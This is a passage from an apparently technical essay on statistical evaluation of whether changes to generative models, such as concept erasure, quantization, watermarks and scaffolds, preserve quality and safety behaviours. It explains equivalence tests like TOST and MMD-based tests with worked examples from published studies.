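- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne;
- members of the same category, such as a goldfish and a guppy;
- things that people often name together, such as the sun and the moon.

The researchers applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a language model, Gemini Flash, to write more than ten prompts per concept, and generated ten images per prompt. They then used CLIP as a classifier to check whether each image showed the requested concept. The first three columns of the table give accuracy on concepts that should have survived erasure. The last column shows how often the classifier still recognised the erased object in the tests with similar-looking objects.

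| Model | Similar objects | Similar artists | Things named together | Erased object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% | 24.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% | 8.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% | 15.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.7% |

Four of the five methods lost about 19 to 21 points on similar objects. UCE lost 2.3 points, which is within the reported uncertainty, but it also erased the least. The usual check on COCO captions would probably dilute such losses, since those captions rarely mention tigers, guppies or minor painters. In the nudity erasures discussed earlier, ESD changed FID on COCO by less than one point in either direction, though the comparison is only suggestive because those erasures were different.

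Accuracy can also hide damage to the images. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to score images for visible distortions, with higher scores meaning fewer. When UCE erased "cat", its score on related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly below the scores of MACE and AdvUnlearn, even though the objects in UCE's images remained the most recognisable. Eleven people from the researchers' institution compared pairs of images and generally preferred the quality of those from the original model. The panel was small, but its preferences agreed with the automated scores.

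In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found larger losses with a different kind of prompt. Their benchmark, SEE, combines 79 COCO objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They generated four images per prompt from the original model and from versions altered by six erasure methods. Four automated judges checked for the requested objects. On concepts that should have survived, accuracy fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, depending on the method and the judge. It fell most for the concepts closest to the erased one. In one example, none of the altered models could draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased.

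The usual tests probably miss these losses because their prompts contain few unusual combinations of attributes. Saha and colleagues describe the standard protocol as accuracy on ten object classes plus FID, LPIPS and the CLIP score. UCE's loss varied with the prompts, from about 2 points on EraseBench's similar objects to about 25 on SEE. Dilution doesn't explain why the tests miss the losses, because the average over SEE's own prompts fell by at least 24 points.

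SEE also tests whether attributes end up on the wrong object. After "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird, which a classifier that only looks for a bird would count as a success. CLIP detected such misplaced attributes in 35% of the original model's images and in 52% to 61% of the altered models' images.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found that erasing a concept can also damage unrelated ones. Across seven erasure methods, accuracy on unrelated concepts ranged from 52.2% to 75.0%. All seven started from the same model, so unless the least damaging method improved on the original, the most damaging one must have lowered accuracy by at least 22.8 points.

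### Regressions that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's Claude models had similar failures in August and early September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of some answers. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for about a month. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. If that bug had lowered the success rate on affected requests by 10 percentage points, the average across all Sonnet 4 requests in that hour would have dropped by only 1.6 points.

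Users noticed that Claude had degraded before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. In a postmortem quoted by Willison (2025) in the blog post *Anthropic*, the company wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives full credit for such a recovery, although a user still sees the mistake and waits for the correction.

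A case from April 2026 is closer to a preservation claim, because it began with a deliberate change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a new instruction that limited the length of answers in Claude Code. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

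The same account describes a bug that affected only a small part of the tool's use. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and finding the cause took over a week. A test suite of only fresh sessions could not have triggered the bug, however many sessions it contained.

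In March, Anthropic also lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, after finding that a lower setting made it slightly less intelligent but much faster. Users complained, and the company reversed the decision in April. Anthropic had detected the loss in its evaluation but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

### When quality holds and refusal falls

An average over a whole set of prompts may be the right measure for a claim about quality but irrelevant to a claim about safety. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether developers can infer a quantized model's safety from its quality. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, making it cheaper to run. The study covers 51 combinations of model and quantization level, using six language models from four families. For each one, Kadadekar measured the quality of ordinary answers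 and, separately, safety behaviours such as refusing harmful requests.

In nine of the 51 combinations, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusal fell by at least 10 points. The table lists all nine. BERTScore measures how closely an answer matches a reference text in meaning. The AWQ and GPTQ methods store weights in 4 bits, and the Q3_K_S and Q2_K formats use roughly 3 and 2 bits.

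| Model | Quantization | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
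| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Chance cannot explain the largest falls in refusal. The changes are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 responses per combination. If those responses are independent, the standard error of a change is at most 4.8 points. The 12-point falls are about 2.6 standard errors, so they are less certain, especially because Kadadekar picked them from dozens of combinations.

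Kadadekar's other main result is that all 36 pairings of a quality metric with a safety metric correlated positively within some models and negatively within others. With six models, a pairing with no real relationship would show mixed signs 31 times out of 32. The result is therefore what one would expect if quality carried no information about safety, and it is not strong evidence that the relationship truly reverses between models.

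The largest models in the study have about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading commercial models, which are far larger. Language models judged the safety tests. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and none of the nine combinations changed category. Two automated judges can still make the same mistake, and Kadadekar did not check their labels against human ones. The 2-point limit on quality is only a practical tolerance, since the study does not include a formal equivalence test.

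The loss of refusal depended on more than the number of bits. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models appear in the table, but none of the six Q4_K_M models do, although that format also uses about 4 bits. Evidence that one quantization method preserved refusal is therefore weak evidence that another method at the same precision does.

### Broad metrics as a first screen

Developers can reply that they use FID and quality scores to discard badly damaged models before running detailed tests, not to prove that every behaviour survived. This is a reasonable use, since these metrics take little compute. If a score gets much worse, by more than bias and noise could produce, that is good evidence of damage, and the developer can reject the model without further testing.

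A small change is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. Kadadekar rejected nine of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models after direct safety tests. Quality had collapsed in only two of them, so a developer who tested safety only after a drop in quality would have approved the other seven.

Kadadekar recommends running quality and safety tests in parallel instead of one after the other. A developer can still run the quality test first and skip the safety tests on models that fail it, as long as the models that pass undergo them. The order matters less than what the developer concludes from a pass. A pass supports a claim about the average of that score on prompts like the ones tested. Claims about related concepts, rare kinds of use or refusal each need their own test.

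A screen can also measure the behaviour of concern. Kadadekar built one from the wording of refusals, including their length and how varied their opening words are. It flagged all nine combinations in the table and a tenth that narrowly missed the quality limit, and it placed 23 of 45 quantized combinations in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar set the thresholds on the same 45 combinations, and advises developers to recalibrate the screen before using it on other models.

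## From no significant difference to a test of equivalence

When developers report that an altered model passed a quality test, they often mean that its score did not differ significantly from the original's. They then argue:

1. If the intervention had changed the score, the test would have found a significant difference.
2. The test found no significant difference.
3. Therefore the intervention did not change the score.

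The argument is valid, and the test results settle the second premise. The first premise is the weak point, and it is easy to leave unstated.

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two true scores were equal. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the difference counts as significant. Otherwise, the data are compatible with no change, but also with every other change inside the confidence interval, some of which may be large.

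### How large a change the test would have found

The first premise is a claim about the test's power to detect a real difference, which depends on how large the difference is.

Suppose an evaluator runs the original model on 1,000 prompts and the altered model on another 1,000, and each succeeds on about 80% of them. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.79 percentage points. A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points. If the intervention truly lowered the success rate by 2 points, only about 20% of such evaluations would find a significant difference. In the other 80%, an evaluator who inferred no degradation from the lack of a significant difference would be wrong.

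The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that an evaluation would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For large samples,

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it for 80% of estimates to clear it. In the example, the minimum detectable effect is 5.0 points. The first premise is therefore reasonable for losses of 5 points or more, but not for a loss of 2 points. For a loss of 1 point, the power is about 9%. Lowering the minimum detectable effect to 2 points would take about 6,300 prompts per model.

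### A watermark with a t-test and a proof

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) cites a nonsignificant difference as evidence that its image watermark does not reduce the quality of a model's output. It also gives a mathematical proof, which is a separate and much stronger argument.

For the statistical argument, Yang and colleagues generated 50,000 watermarked and 50,000 ordinary images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and divided each set into ten groups of 5,000. They computed each group's FID against 5,000 COCO photographs and compared the two averages with a t-test, which divides the difference by its standard error. The average FID was 25.20 for the watermarked images and 25.23 for the ordinary ones. The t-value was 0.357, below the 2.101 needed for significance. Five other watermarks had significant t-values. Yang and colleagues write that a lower t-value makes it more probable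 that the averages are equal, and that their own low value "indirectly confirms" that the watermark is lossless.

But a t-value can be low because the difference is small or because the data are noisy. The CLIP score results include a case of each. Gaussian Shading and another watermark, Stable Signature, had nearly the same t-value, 0.69 and 0.71. Gaussian Shading changed the average score by 0.0002 and Stable Signature by 0.0007, but Stable Signature's groups varied about five times as much. The published averages and standard deviations suggest that the loss could be as large as about 0.002 with Stable Signature, but only about 0.0002 with Gaussian Shading.

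The FID data are better evidence than the t-test suggests. The standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so the 90% confidence interval for the change in FID runs from −0.19 to +0.13. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to have masked a rise of more than 0.13. The interval does not account for a difference in bias, and it applies only to the distance from photographs.

The proof concerns the whole distribution of images. Stable Diffusion starts each image from a grid of random numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian. Gaussian Shading repeats a 256-bit watermark until there is one bit for every number, then encrypts the bits with the ChaCha20 cipher. Each encrypted bit determines whether its number comes from the lower or upper half of the Gaussian. The encrypted bits look like fair coin flips, so the numbers still look like draws from the full Gaussian.

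If the cipher is secure, no efficient test, including any based on FID, can distinguish watermarked images from ordinary ones. If some efficient program could, anyone could use it to break the cipher. They would turn a string of bits into noise and the noise into an image, which are both efficient computations, and then run the program on the image to tell whether the bits were the cipher's output or truly random.

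The proof depends on using a new cipher key for every image, which the original method needs according to *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), a later paper by the same group. If an operator reused the same key and watermark, the encrypted bits would be the same each time, and each number in the starting grid would have the same sign in every image. The proof also covers only the method, not the code that runs it. An FID comparison is a useful check for programming errors, but the claim of losslessness rests on the proof.

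### Why adequate power does not repair the argument

One fix is to accept a nonsignificant result only if the test had enough power to detect a change that matters. Drug researchers used this rule for years to compare generic drugs with the originals. They declared two products equivalent if the difference in the amount of drug reaching the blood was not significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect an unacceptable difference. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that more precise data can make a product fail this rule.

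In Schuirmann's example, a difference of up to 20 units is acceptable, and the observed difference in a small study is 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the products count as equivalent under the rule. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant and the products no longer count as equivalent, even though there is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

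The rule's error rate is also hard to control. If the true difference is exactly at the limit, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence depends on the precision and size of the study. Schuirmann calculated that this chance could reach 6% in a study with 10 degrees of freedom (roughly 12 subjects) and 9.6% with 40, and that its maximum approaches 20% as studies grow. In very precise studies the chance falls to almost zero, but then the rule also rejects products with small, acceptable differences. A developer who used the rule to compare two models on a million prompts would likewise reject acceptable changes, since few interventions leave a score exactly unchanged.

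### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's alternative reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is now that the change is at least as large as a stated limit, the equivalence margin, and the evaluator needs evidence to reject it. If Δ is the margin and δ the true change, then

- null hypothesis: δ ≤ −Δ or δ ≥ Δ;
- alternative hypothesis: −Δ < δ < Δ.

The procedure, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, has the following steps:

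1. Fix Δ before seeing the data.
2. Estimate the change, D, and its standard error, SE.
3. Test whether the change is above −Δ. This test passes if (D + Δ)/SE is greater than 1.645.
4. Test whether the change is below Δ. This test passes if (Δ − D)/SE is greater than 1.645.
5. Conclude that the scores are equivalent only if both tests pass.

The value 1.645 applies to large samples and gives each test a 5% chance of passing wrongly when the true change is exactly at its limit. Running two tests does not raise the overall error above 5%, because a change that is too large lies beyond only one limit, and the test for that limit would have to pass by mistake for the change to be accepted.

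Rearranging steps 3 and 4 gives a simpler rule. The 90% confidence interval, which runs from D − 1.645 × SE to D + 1.645 × SE, must lie entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% rather than 95% because the interval leaves out 5% on each side, matching the two 5% tests.

TOST reverses both verdicts in the drug example. With a standard error of 6, the estimate is 10/6 = 1.67 standard errors from the nearer limit, below the 1.81 that such a small study requires, so equivalence is not shown. With a standard error of 2, the estimate is 5 standard errors from the limit, and equivalence is shown. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* compares TOST with the t-test and notes that TOST does not favour samples with large standard deviations. An evaluator who collects too little data will fail to show equivalence.

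Failing to show equivalence does not show that the models differ. A larger evaluation of the same two models might still succeed.

### Identical scores that do not show equivalence

Suppose the original and the altered model each score 80% in the example with 1,000 prompts per run, and the developer fixed a margin of ±2 points in advance. The observed difference is zero, so it cannot be statistically significant. But the standard error is still 1.79 points, and the 90% interval runs from −2.9 to +2.9 points, past the margin on both sides. The evaluation therefore does not show equivalence.

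A difference of zero is the most favourable result possible, so no other result would have shown equivalence either. With fewer than about 2,170 prompts per run, the interval is wider than the margin whatever the scores are. A developer can calculate this before generating any output.

With 2,170 prompts, however, the evaluation would succeed only if the two scores came out almost equal. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, the number of prompts per run has to be

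n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.645 + 1.28)²/0.02² ≈ 6,850

The 1.28 leaves a 10% chance that the estimate falls too low and a 10% chance that it falls too high. The equivalence test needs only slightly more prompts than the 6,300 that an ordinary significance test needs to detect a 2-point change with the same power. It needs so many mainly because 2 points is a small change to measure.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the intervention changed nothing. If the intervention actually lowers performance by 1 point, the true value is only 1 point from the limit, and the evaluation needs about 20,000 prompts per run. It can need fewer if both models answer the same prompts.

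### Non-inferiority

Many preservation claims are only that the altered model is not worse. A non-inferiority test can support this weaker claim. When higher scores are better, the test requires only that the lower end of the 90% interval lie above −Δ. In the 80% example, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin needs about 4,950 prompts per run, because only an estimate that is too low can make it fail.

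A claim that compression did not reduce a model's accuracy needs a non-inferiority test, because nobody would object to a gain. So does a claim that a model still refuses harmful requests. A claim that the overall refusal rate did not change needs an equivalence test, because a fall could mean that the model answers more harmful requests and a rise could mean that it refuses more harmless ones. A developer who measures refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately can run a non-inferiority test on each.

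Results for watermarks show how much the choice matters. The table gives the FID results of Yang and colleagues, with 90% intervals calculated from their published averages and standard deviations.

| Watermark | Average FID | t-value | Change in FID, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.23 | – | – |
| Gaussian Shading | 25.20 | 0.36 | −0.19 to +0.13 |
| Stable Signature | 25.45 | 2.48 | +0.08 to +0.36 |
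| Tree-Ring | 25.43 | 2.58 | +0.08 to +0.32 |
| DwtDct | 24.97 | 3.03 | −0.40 to −0.12 |
| DwtDctSvd | 24.45 | 8.25 | −0.94 to −0.62 |
| RivaGAN | 24.24 | 12.29 | −1.12 to −0.86 |

If the margin had been 0.5 FID, all six watermarks would be non-inferior and four would be equivalent to no watermark, although three of those four differ from it significantly. The two that fail the equivalence test have better FIDs than the unmarked images. It seems unlikely that they improved the images, because they work by editing finished images and Yang and colleagues report visible artifacts from both. The two-sided test is the right one because a watermark should leave images unchanged, so a large gain counts against the claim as much as a large loss.

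### Significant and still equivalent

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied TOST to the effects of scaffolds, which are software that wraps a language model in extra steps. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first with direct prompts and then with three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. Gringras registered an equivalence margin of ±2 points before collecting the data.

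Over all models and benchmarks, ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the 90% interval, from −1.19 to −0.30, lies well inside the margin. The pooled effect is therefore probably not zero, but it is too small to matter by the registered standard. The multi-agent scaffold gave nearly the same result. Both findings can hold because the significance test is for detecting a difference from zero, while the equivalence test is for showing that the difference is small. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that both tests, only one or neither may reject the null hypothesis.

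For ReAct, the equivalence result was also more robust than the finding of a significant difference. Intervals that ignore the overlap in test items run from −1.6 to +0.1, so they include zero but still lie inside the margin.

The changes on some individual benchmarks are much larger than the pooled figures. The table gives the change in the share of safe answers in percentage points, with its 90% interval. BBQ tests for social bias, the sycophancy benchmark for agreeing with the user's opinions, and TruthfulQA for repeating common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

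| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 (−0.72 to +0.31) | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 (−1.13 to +1.70) | +2.06 (+0.85 to +3.31) | +0.24 (−1.54 to +2.07) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 (−0.06 to +1.29) | +4.13 (+3.20 to +5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | −0.48 (−1.24 to +0.28) | +6.68 (+5.04 to +8.35) |

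Only four of the 12 comparisons meet the 2-point margin: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and multi-agent on XSTest/OR-Bench. In six others, the whole interval lies outside the margin, so the change is almost certainly larger than 2 points. The remaining two, both on sycophancy, are undecided because their intervals cross the upper limit. If the claim were only that a scaffold does not reduce safety by more than 2 points, eight of the 12 would pass.

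Map-reduce on sycophancy is the comparison where treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of equivalence would lead to the wrong conclusion. The change of +0.24 points is not significant and looks negligible, but its interval extends just past the equivalence margin. The average also combines opposite effects, since under map-reduce the share of safe answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4. Even a successful equivalence test on the average would not have shown equivalence for either model.

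A separate test for each model would need more data. Gringras calculated a minimum detectable effect of 5.8 points for one model on one benchmark, assuming 500 cases, a 90% baseline and independent samples. Under the same assumptions, the difference between two identical scores would have a 90% interval of about ±3.1 points, which is too wide to show equivalence within a 2-point margin. Gringras calls the 5.8-point figure pessimistic because the models answered the same cases under each condition.

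### Where a margin comes from

A statistician can calculate how much data a margin requires, but not how large the margin should be. Schuirmann insisted that experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, not statisticians, should make that choice. For a generative model, the choice depends on how much harm a change would do and who would bear it.

The most direct way to set a margin is to start from the harm that a drop in performance would cause. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and noted that the same margin means different things at different baselines. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and an intervention lowers this to 96%, the number of harmful answers doubles. If the rate falls from 70% to 68%, the number rises by only about 7%. On a service that receives a million harmful requests a year, either fall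 would mean 20,000 more harmful answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the requests ask for, so one margin for all of them is hard to defend. Setting a margin this way is harder still for FID or MMD, because their units have no obvious connection to what users experience.

Developers can also base the margin on the noise floor, the variation between models that differ only in their training seed. If retraining with a new seed moves a model's FID by 1.3%, as in the image generators that Dufour and colleagues trained, users of such models already experience changes of that size. This is a reasonable argument for treating a smaller change as unimportant, but retraining is as likely to improve a model as to damage it, whereas a harmful intervention makes every model worse. The margin also has to reflect real variation between models. If it were based on the standard error of the evaluation,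 it would grow as the sample shrank, and equivalence would again be easier to claim with less data.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, show how much a finding of equivalence can depend on the margin. They compared five designs for a small language model, using a margin of 0.03 in prediction loss, or about one point of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. All ten pairs of designs were equivalent, although six pairs differed detectably. The largest observed difference was 0.023. A sixth design, with more parameters in the part under study, beat the best of the five by 0.033, which they treat as a real difference. With a margin of 0.02, the five designs would not all have been equivalent, and with a margin of 0.05, the sixth might have counted as equivalent too.

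The result also did not carry over to question-answering benchmarks. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared three of the designs on three benchmarks with a margin of 2 points, and only one of the nine comparisons showed equivalence. The design with the best perplexity scored worst on two of the benchmarks. They caution that models this small perform close to chance on these tests.

The easiest way to justify a limit is to cite precedent. Kadadekar, Gringras, and Ternovtsii and Bilak all used a limit of 2 points on some score. A shared convention makes studies easier to compare and keeps developers from picking a convenient number. But the precedent applies only if the scores and their uses are similar, and 2 points of accuracy on a quiz are hardly comparable to 2 points of refusal rate.

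A limit must also apply to the confidence interval, not just to the observed change. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) adjusted language models' internal activations and accepted a setting only if the observed accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks fell by no more than 5 points. If the true loss were exactly 5 points, about half of evaluations would meet this limit, compared with 5% for a non-inferiority test. Bonás and colleagues accurately describe their limit as a rule for selecting settings. They are also careful to report that their main comparisons between two ways of deriving the adjustment establish neither an advantage nor equivalence.

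### Margins chosen after the results

The 5% error rate of TOST holds only if the margin does not depend on the data. In the 1,000-prompt example, the interval of ±2.9 points is too wide for a 2-point margin but fits within a 3-point one. A developer who sees the interval first can always choose a margin wide enough to pass. Registering the margin in advance, as Gringras did, prevents this.

When nobody fixed a margin in advance, the evaluator can report the smallest margin at which the data show equivalence. This is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 2.9 points in the 1,000-prompt example and 0.19 FID for Gaussian Shading. It is a valid bound because the true change exceeds it in no more than about 5% of evaluations. Readers can also compare it with the largest change they would accept. The verdict can depend heavily on that limit. By the intervals published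 in Gringras, one of the 12 comparisons is equivalent at a margin of 1 point, four at 2 points, five at 3 and six at 5.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a bound of this kind instead of a nonsignificant difference. The study tested whether language models can detect when someone has altered their internal computations. It scored their reports with AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pooled score was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.0015.

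A tight bound is informative only if the measure can detect the effect, so Ferrara added a positive control, a model fine-tuned to report such alterations, which scored close to 1 in the same procedure. Evaluators of image models can do the same by deliberately damaging a model and checking that the score changes. Without that check, a model might pass an equivalence test on a metric such as KID simply because the metric hardly responds to a loss of diversity. Relying on one measure is also risky. In one model Ferrara tested, the yes-or-no answers carried no information about the alterations, but the model's stated confidence scored 0.647.

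### Losses that add up

A margin that is acceptable for one test may allow too much degradation when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, removes a concept, compresses the weights and adds a watermark, testing each new version against the previous one with a 2-point non-inferiority margin. If each step lowers the true score by 1 point, all four versions can pass, and the final model is 4 points worse than the original.

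Dividing the margin among the steps would prevent this but require much larger samples. Each of four steps would get a margin of half a point, and the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin. In the 80% example, each non-inferiority test would need about 79,000 prompts per run instead of 4,950.

Comparing every version with the original model, using the full 2-point margin, requires less testing. By the second step, the total loss would be 2 points, exactly at the limit, and the test would pass only about 5% of the time. The developer has to keep the original model or its outputs and not treat each approved version as the new baseline.

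## Equivalence tests for whole distributions

Two one-sided tests can show that a single score, such as accuracy, changed by less than a margin. To claim that an altered model still has the same distribution of outputs, an evaluator has to test a distance between distributions, such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Three kinds of test use such a distance, each with a different null hypothesis. Let D be the true distance between the output distributions of the original and altered models, and let ε and θ be limits that the evaluator sets in advance.

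| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equality test | D = 0 | The distributions differ |
| Tolerance test | D ≤ ε | They differ by more than ε |
| Equivalence test | D ≥ θ | They differ by less than θ |

Only the equivalence test can support a preservation claim, because the other two can only show a difference.

### Permutation tests of equality

The usual equality test is a permutation test. The evaluator:

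1. computes the MMD between images from the original model and images from the altered one;
2. pools the images, shuffles the labels "original" and "altered", and computes the MMD again;
3. repeats the shuffle, for example 99 times;
4. counts how many of the 100 values, including the observed one, are at least as large as the observed one, and divides by 100 to get the p-value.

If the two distributions are the same, the true labels are no different from another random shuffle, so the observed MMD is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The p-value is then 0.05 or less in at most 5% of evaluations, whatever the sample size.

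This argument holds for any statistic. Hao Chen ran a permutation test on the 512 noise images that had a better FID than real photographs, using a statistic that combines six measures of similarity. None of 499 shuffles produced a value as large as the observed one, so the p-value was 0.002. The p-value for the held-out photographs was 0.328.

With enough images, an equality test rejects almost any altered model. If an intervention raises the share of ones in the feature that is 0 or 1 from 50% to 51%, a permutation test with KID would detect the change in about 7% of evaluations with 1,000 images per model, 29% with 10,000 and 99% with 100,000. Few interventions leave a distribution exactly unchanged (a watermark with a proof of losslessness, such as Gaussian Shading, comes close), so the test's result depends largely on the sample size.

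### Model Equality Testing

An equality test is useful when any difference matters. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used one to check whether companies that sell access to Meta's openly available Llama language models run them unmodified. A company might quantize a model to save money without telling its customers.

The test compares texts from the service with texts from the published weights. Its kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token (a word or part of a word), and only texts written for the same prompt are compared. The test could therefore detect a model that swapped its answers to two prompts, which KID would miss.

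To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues altered five Llama and Mistral models by quantizing them or adding a watermark. The models continued 25 short Wikipedia excerpts by up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten continuations per excerpt from each model, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when Gao and colleagues had trained the model on code for only 42 steps and tested it on Wikipedia text. So an intervention aimed at one kind of output can measurably change another, although detection alone doesn't show that the change matters.

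They then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged the 11 whose texts differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Some differences were large. The squared MMD between Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B and the published model was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a coding benchmark, the squared MMD between two services accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps, so it only moderately predicted lost performance.

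The 20 services that passed may still have altered their models. The audit used a stricter significance level than the power experiments and compared characters instead of tokens, which made changes harder to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, warns against treating a pass as "certifying faithful serving".

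### Tolerance tests

A tolerance test ignores differences that are too small to matter. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from particle physics. Physicists compare collision data with simulations of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Because the simulations are only approximate, a small mismatch is not evidence of new physics. A tolerance test checks whether the mismatch is larger than the simulation's known errors, but a larger tolerance lowers the test's power.

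*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to altered models. The auditor sends each new prompt to the original and altered models, scores both answers and bets that the scores differ by more than the tolerance. Winning bets increase the auditor's imaginary wealth. The auditor can check this wealth after every prompt and raise an alarm once it has grown twentyfold, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% if the true difference is within the tolerance.

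In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) develop a tolerance test based on MMD. They write that a failure to reject should be read as "within tolerance", which repeats the mistake of treating a nonsignificant difference as no difference.

They also explain why shuffling labels doesn't work when the null hypothesis allows the distributions to differ. Images from the two models are then not interchangeable, so MMD values computed after shuffling don't show how the MMD varies when the null hypothesis is true. Equivalence tests have the same problem and need another way to set their thresholds.

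### Two equivalence tests based on MMD

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, present two such tests. The null hypothesis in both is that the MMD is at least θ. The paper defines MMD as the square root of the quantity that KID estimates, so a margin of θ = 0.03 corresponds to a KID of 0.0009.

The simpler test assumes that the error of the squared MMD estimate follows a normal distribution. The evaluator estimates the squared MMD and its standard error, and declares equivalence if

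estimated MMD² + 1.645 × standard error < θ²

The left side is an upper confidence bound. No lower bound is needed because a distance cannot be negative. This test extends one in *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function* (Chen, Meintanis and Zhu, 2021) that was designed for samples of equal size. For any fixed margin above zero, the extended test's rate of false equivalence verdicts is at most 5% in the limit of large samples.

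With a small margin, it can take a large sample to get close to that limit. Like KID, the estimate is skewed near a distance of zero. Its estimated standard error also shrinks with the estimated distance, so a sample that happens to make the models look close also makes the estimate look precise.

The second test avoids the normal approximation by using the triangle inequality. The true distance between two models cannot exceed the measured distance between their samples plus the distance of each sample from its own population. The evaluator cannot measure those last two distances but can imitate them by resampling:

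1. Compute the MMD between the two samples, self-pairs included, and take the square root.
2. Draw n images with replacement from the original model's n images, and compute the MMD between this resample and the full sample.
3. Do the same for the altered model, and add the two distances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find the value η that 95% of the sums fall below.
5. Declare equivalence if the measured MMD plus η is less than θ.

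The sum in step 5 is also an upper confidence bound on the true MMD, and the evaluator can report it even without a margin. The bound is conservative because it allows for both samples having errors in the worst direction at once.

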